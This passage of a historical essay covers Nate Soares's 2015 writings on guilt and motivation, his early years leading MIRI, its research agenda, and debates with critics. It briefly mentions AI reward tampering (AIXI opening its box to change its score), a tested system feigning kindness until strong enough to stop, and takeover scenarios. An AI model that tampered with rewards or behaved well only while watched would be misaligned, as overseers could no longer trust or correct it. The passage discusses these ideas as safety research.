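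In the opening post, *Replacing guilt* (2015), Soares describes people who watch television all evening and work frantically the next day to make up for it, and others who feel guilty whenever they stop before they collapse. He thinks this kind of guilt is especially common among effective altruists. He considers it unhealthy, and inefficient because it seems to drain his friends of the energy to work. He bases this on his impression of the people around him and doesn't back it with research.

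An essay from earlier that year, which Soares later placed first in the series, is about how hard to try. When students have a paper to write, "slackers" do as little as they can get away with, and "tryers" make it as good as they can. Soares thinks both have let the teacher's scale replace their own goals. He says a student should work out what the paper is for, decide how good it has to be for that purpose, and get there with as little effort as possible. If the student only needs to pass, making the paper any better is wasted work. He advises leaving a margin for error, since people tend to be overconfident.

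He applies the same rule to saving lives. A rescuer at a burning building eventually has to leave one survivor and go back for the next. But he accepts that some targets are out of reach, and that people should then get as close as they can. So the rule gives little relief to someone trying to prevent human extinction, because their work is never good enough to stop. They need a separate reason to rest, which Soares gave later in the series. According to Akash's *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, the aim is to get the most done over the long term, and people who exhaust themselves every day get less done.

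Soares also describes a "listless guilt", the vague sense after a day of video games that there must be more to life, which isn't tied to a particular task. He often found it in people who believed that nobody really cares about anything except their own satisfaction. In *The Stamp Collector*, dated 26 April, Soares (2015) tried to show that this belief rests on a mistake.

Soares describes a robot that always chooses whatever will get it the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that it knows the world only through its sensors and a model in its computer. They conclude that it can't really be after stamps, which are outside its head, and must be trying to raise a stamp counter inside it. Soares replies that the program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. It just takes whichever action it expects to bring the most stamps. Someone could build a robot that cared only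 about its counter, but that robot would accept an offer to raise the counter without adding any stamps. The stamp-collecting robot refuses, and the philosophers save their theory by deciding that refusing must give it some other inner reward.

Soares argues that people who say a mother risks her life for her child only because it pleases her are reasoning in the same way. If every possible choice counts as seeking pleasure, the theory explains nothing. In a later post he proposes a test for humans, in which someone offers you a dollar to let them shoot your dog, erase your memory of the deal and make you go on seeing the dog as if it were alive. Soares says that most people refuse, though they would never notice the loss.

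The robot example shows that a mind can aim at things outside itself, and the dog example suggests that human minds sometimes do, but neither shows how often. One reader objected that people donate more when others are watching, which suggests that they want to look generous. That is evidence of mixed motives, which Soares had no need to deny. Alice, for example, gave her $20 partly under social pressure.

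### Against "should"

By early June 2015 Soares had published three essays on the word "should". He thought people use it to threaten themselves. Someone who wakes up ill and thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" must choose between making an unpleasant trip and being a bad person. If they think instead "I would feel better at work if I had some medicine", they can weigh the trip against the illness and choose either. Soares advised readers to count how often they said "should" and replace it each time with the actual consequences.

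He then told them to stop doing things merely because they should. A friend objected that she would never clean her room. Soares answered that either she would find she didn't mind the mess, or she would mind it and clean the room because she wanted to. This answer doesn't address the fact that people often want a result and still can't make themselves do the work. Soares acknowledged this gap and promised to return to it.

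The advice matters more when someone is choosing between ice cream and a donation to fight malaria. Soares expected that some people would give less once they stopped forcing themselves. He thought the world lost far more charity when people came to resent their own wish to help, but he had no figures for either group. He asked people to work on the world's largest problems because they wanted them solved, and he accepted that people who didn't want that would leave.

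On whether anyone is ever obliged to help, Soares wrote that no authority beyond human beings decides what is right, and that what you should do depends on your own mind and situation. At the June question session, someone asked whether this was moral relativism and whether it also covered people with objectionable values. Soares said he would not use the term. In his view there are facts about what you value, but "they're facts about you", and you can be wrong about them. If Alice says she thinks murder is acceptable, he doesn't have to believe that she really does. He compared values to arithmetic, where people make up the rules but can't then decide what seven plus two equals.

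This explains how Daniel could have been mistaken about how much he cared. It doesn't fully answer the question, because people may not share the same values the way they share the same arithmetic. If someone understood themselves perfectly and still valued cruelty, Soares could oppose them, but on his account he could not say they were mistaken.

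## What did he say he would do as director?

Ten days after he took over, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015). When someone asked what the next level was for MIRI, he said he aimed for a larger research team and more contact with mainstream academia. He expected to spend much more of his own time on global coordination and with interested academics, and much less on particular mathematical problems.

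### Hiring and money

According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), the research team's three members were Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had joined in March. Jessica Taylor, who had just studied machine learning at Stanford, would become the fourth in August. Soares said that the three were running workshops, assessing recruits, going to conferences, doing research, writing it up and trying to publish it, and that the writing was holding them back. Journals had also rejected several papers because of what he called their "weird AI motivation", though he now expected fewer such rejections.

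Soares thought talent was scarcer than money. MIRI had four or five more workshops planned for the summer, and if it hired a handful of people by the end of the year, money would probably become the limit again. He was following a lesson he said Muehlhauser had tried to teach him, to work on the biggest constraint instead of everything that seems important enough.

Another questioner asked how MIRI measured its success. Soares joked that it counted the friendly AIs it had produced, then listed papers, forum posts, conferences, collaborations, workshop attendance, the size of the team and the number of outsiders who had produced a technical result. He also tracked progress on the core problems but called that measure "very fuzzy". Most of these numbers measure activity, and a group could raise nearly all of them while working on the wrong problems. Results from outsiders and papers in prestigious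 journals are better evidence, because they require someone outside MIRI to find the research worth their time.

On 1 July, MIRI announced in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that it had received a $299,310 grant from the Future of Life Institute. The money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. Of the grant, $250,000 would support MIRI's own research over three years, and the rest would go to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. MIRI also changed its summer fundraiser. In earlier years, large donors had promised to match small donors' gifts, but GiveWell and others doubted that such schemes work, and MIRI conceded that most of its large donors would give anyway.

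For its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI (2015) published five targets and what it would do at each. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers beyond those already on their way, and with $500,000 it could build a team of about ten. With $6 million it would set up several groups to attack the alignment problem from very different angles. Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any earlier one. Bourgon (2016) wrote in *2015 in review* that the team had six members by the end of the year, twice as many as in January, even though Soares had stopped doing research. The team was still short of ten, and one recruit had postponed his start. Soares seems to have been right that people were harder to find than money.

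### A computer the size of Jupiter

On 27 July 2015, Soares posted *MIRI's Approach*, in which he explained what the new researchers would do. Nobody had a smarter-than-human machine to study, so MIRI looked for problems it couldn't solve even if the task were far simpler. From these it chose the ones that mathematicians could work on at once, that ordinary AI research probably wouldn't solve, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine.

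Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet, laboratories and robotic factories. Its only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody needs to worry about human values or running out of computing power. Soares said nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal, even under these conditions.

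He contrasted this with tasks that such a computer could solve by brute force. Suppose an unbreakable box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer could try every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard guesses that didn't fit the box's behavior so far and give more weight to shorter ones, usually halving the weight for each extra bit. Then it would give the answers that the remaining guesses predicted would score best. AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideal intelligent agent with unlimited computing power, works roughly this way.

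AIXI doesn't need to interpret its guesses, because it only uses the scores they predict. If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score. Someone who wants diamond needs a program that can find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the right bonds. The program must also keep the same goal when its model of physics improves. If it first treats atoms as basic and later discovers protons, it should conclude that carbon is the atom with six protons, rather than decide that none of these atoms is "true carbon" and search the universe for some.

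Soares objected to the idea of avoiding the puzzle by rewarding the machine whenever it seemed to be making diamond. He said that such a machine pursues the reward, and that people can't always control a system much more intelligent than themselves by rewarding it.

At the June session, Soares divided the alignment problem into three tasks. Researchers had to learn how to point an AI at any goal at all, how to make one that helps its makers correct its flaws (a property called corrigibility), and how to make one that safely learns human values from data. The diamond machine belongs to the first task. The machine in his cancer example lacks corrigibility.

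Most of MIRI's technical agenda was about the first task. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which released the agenda in December 2014, listed six supporting papers, one on corrigibility, one on learning values and four on how a reliable agent should reason. These four covered trust in successors, models of the world, decision theory (including how an agent should judge what would happen if it did something it isn't going to do) and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to claims that follow from what you know but would take too long to work out, such as whether a long calculation will output a 3. AIXI doesn't face this problem because it is larger than the world it reasons about, but any real machine is inside its world and smaller than it.

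In June someone asked when MIRI would move on to human values, and Soares answered that it was already dividing its time between all three tasks. The split was very uneven. Bourgon later described learning values as a low priority for 2015 and corrigibility as a middling one, and reported less progress on corrigibility than MIRI had expected. The best results were on logical uncertainty. One method respected known logical relations, so the chances it gave of a calculation producing a 3 and producing a 7 never added up to more than 1. Another learned from patterns, such as 8 and 3 turning up equally often in the digits of pi. The two methods seemed incompatible, and MIRI's researchers didn't find a way to combine them until 2016.

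Soares hoped that within five years MIRI would have a version of AIXI that lives inside its own world and can pursue a goal there, though he called this "wildly optimistic". He never meant anyone to run it, and compared it to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which explained how a computer could play perfectly given time to search every line of play. No machine could do that, and practical programs took more than four decades to beat the world champion, but they used the idea of searching a tree of moves. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess at all. Soares thought people trying to build safe AI were closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's.

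He also thought testing alone was too risky. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. One of its designs left out the usual capacitors and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that ignored radio waves would never have revealed this. The example shows that a search can find solutions its designers didn't think of, and that tests miss whatever the testers leave out. But the trick relied on ordinary physics that engineers already understood, so it doesn't show that the missing tool is a theory of ideal reasoning.

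### Two ways to a good outcome

Soares gave a 90 per cent range of 5 to 80 years for the arrival of AI, or between 2020 and 2095. He was more confident that takeoff would be fast, and said that all the AI scientists at his table at a recent dinner, including some who were sceptical about long-term safety, had told him they expected the same. This puzzled him, because only a minority of respondents expected a fast takeoff in a survey reported by Bostrom. A commenter suggested that the guests might have followed whoever spoke first.

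He expected that in the long run a single system, or a single group controlling one, would end up in charge. Power would stay divided only if many systems remained at about the same level for a long time, which he thought difficult but not impossible.

He could see only two ways for AI development to end well. Somebody might build an aligned AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones from improving themselves. Or countries might coordinate well enough to take their time, or to learn to copy human brains into computers without anyone building a crude brain-like AI along the way. Both looked hard to him, but aligned AI looked "slightly more promising".

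Someone worried to Soares that MIRI's work would be useless if companies reached AI by trial and error without needing the theory, and harmful if the theory helped somebody build a dangerous system sooner. Soares admitted that a good account of logical uncertainty would probably speed up AI. But he thought almost every path without such work led to disaster anyway, so the research would make some disasters happen sooner and prevent a few others. He would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

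That is a fair trade only if the lost years matter little. Coordination between countries takes time, so research that brings AI closer makes his other route harder, and he had said he strongly supported attempts to widen it. The comparison also assumes that ten years would be enough to finish the theory, but he had just called five years wildly optimistic for one large part of it.

### Mathematics without machines

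In the article on unproven causes that came up at the June session, Hurford had also argued that people rarely influence the distant future on purpose. Soares thought that was true of social change but not of mathematics. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov had given probability firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. Soares added that if any one team was unlikely to solve alignment, that was a reason to fund more teams.

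These precedents are impressive, but Soares chose them because they succeeded. To know how often people can build a theory decades before anyone needs it, he would also have to count the theories that never became useful, which few people remember.

Hurford replied that "unproven" had been the wrong word, and that he had meant work without quick feedback or experiments. Soares insisted that mathematicians do get quick feedback, because a proof either works or it doesn't. For example, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had defined an agent that would be indifferent to having its goals changed, and Fallenstein had then found a way to blackmail it. Researchers can use this kind of feedback to find flaws within an idea, but not to learn whether anyone will build a machine that the idea describes, which was Hurford's concern. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong had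 already suggested that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive working system helps people think about safety.

Jacob Cannell made the most detailed case for experiments in the comments under *MIRI's Approach*. He wanted to start with perhaps a hundred childlike AI systems, keep the designs that behaved best, and check that they stayed kind as they became more numerous and more capable. He thought unlimited computing power made the diamond problem harder because it led people to imagine a complete model of the future and then define a goal for all of it. Children start with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it. He wrote that everything in modern AI is an approximation, and that engineers find out what works by trying it.

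Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions either, and that anyone with too much computing power could decide not to use it. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from long lists of hand-written rules. He said their makers could have said that the world was too messy for anything better, but Judea Pearl and others later developed a general method for reasoning about causes and probabilities that replaced many of the rules. Cannell replied that Pearl's method had replaced them in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were what finally replaced expert systems.

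Another commenter improved on Cannell's point about computing power. More computing power can't make a problem harder, but assuming you have it can lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. A machine with limited computing power would never have one true model of the world. It would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, so its builders would have to work out how to connect them, whether or not they cared about safety. If that is right, part of the diamond problem fails MIRI's own test, which was to choose problems that ordinary research wouldn't solve.

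Cannell's plan has a serious weakness too, which someone else raised. A system that understood it was being tested might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. Selecting the kindest-looking systems would not remove that risk, and might favour the ones best at looking kind.

Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who had built a general AI. Soares expected the programmer to be able to explain how the system built its model of the world, and wondered whether Cannell expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell thought the programmer would use neural networks but would know in detail what they were doing. Cannell was right that neural networks would become the leading approach, but their makers only partly understand them, as Soares feared.

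### Dewey's estimate

At the June 2015 session, Daniel Dewey, who then worked at Oxford, commented that MIRI's research served several good strategies at once. In 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, he published his view of the part of the agenda about ideal reasoning. He estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that this research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

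Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in an advanced system could be catastrophic. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that good basic science should have won over more AI researchers by then. Because of these doubts, his estimate was about 20 per cent. He halved that because he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure. If that worked, there would be little need for MIRI's theory.

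Soares replied that he didn't expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about small early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He thought a careful team was more likely to see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it than to cause a catastrophe.

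Dewey's doubt about the theory's usefulness has held up well. He said it was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time, and that is what happened. Companies also now train their models on human examples and approval, much as he hoped, although it is still unclear whether this will keep much more capable systems safe. Even at 10 per cent, he wanted MIRI's research done because hardly anyone else would do it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

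### After 2015

In July 2016, MIRI moved about half its research time to a second agenda, on machine learning (*New paper*, 2016). It began another research push in 2017, and in 2020 Soares judged that it had largely failed.

In June 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares went from executive director to president. MIRI explained that Soares had long concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the daily work. MIRI (2023) added that technical research was "no longer our top priority". In a 2024 strategy update, Bourgon put policy and communications first and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. So MIRI had come to prefer the route that Soares had ranked slightly lower in 2015, though it thought that route was unlikely to succeed too.

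Soares and Yudkowsky made their case to the public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. That November, their colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By mid-2026 Soares was giving long interviews and had appeared at a CNBC summit for chief executives, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In the autumn he, Bourgon and Yudkowsky endorsed, on MIRI's behalf, a statement by Aaron Scher on the threat of extinction from superintelligent AI.
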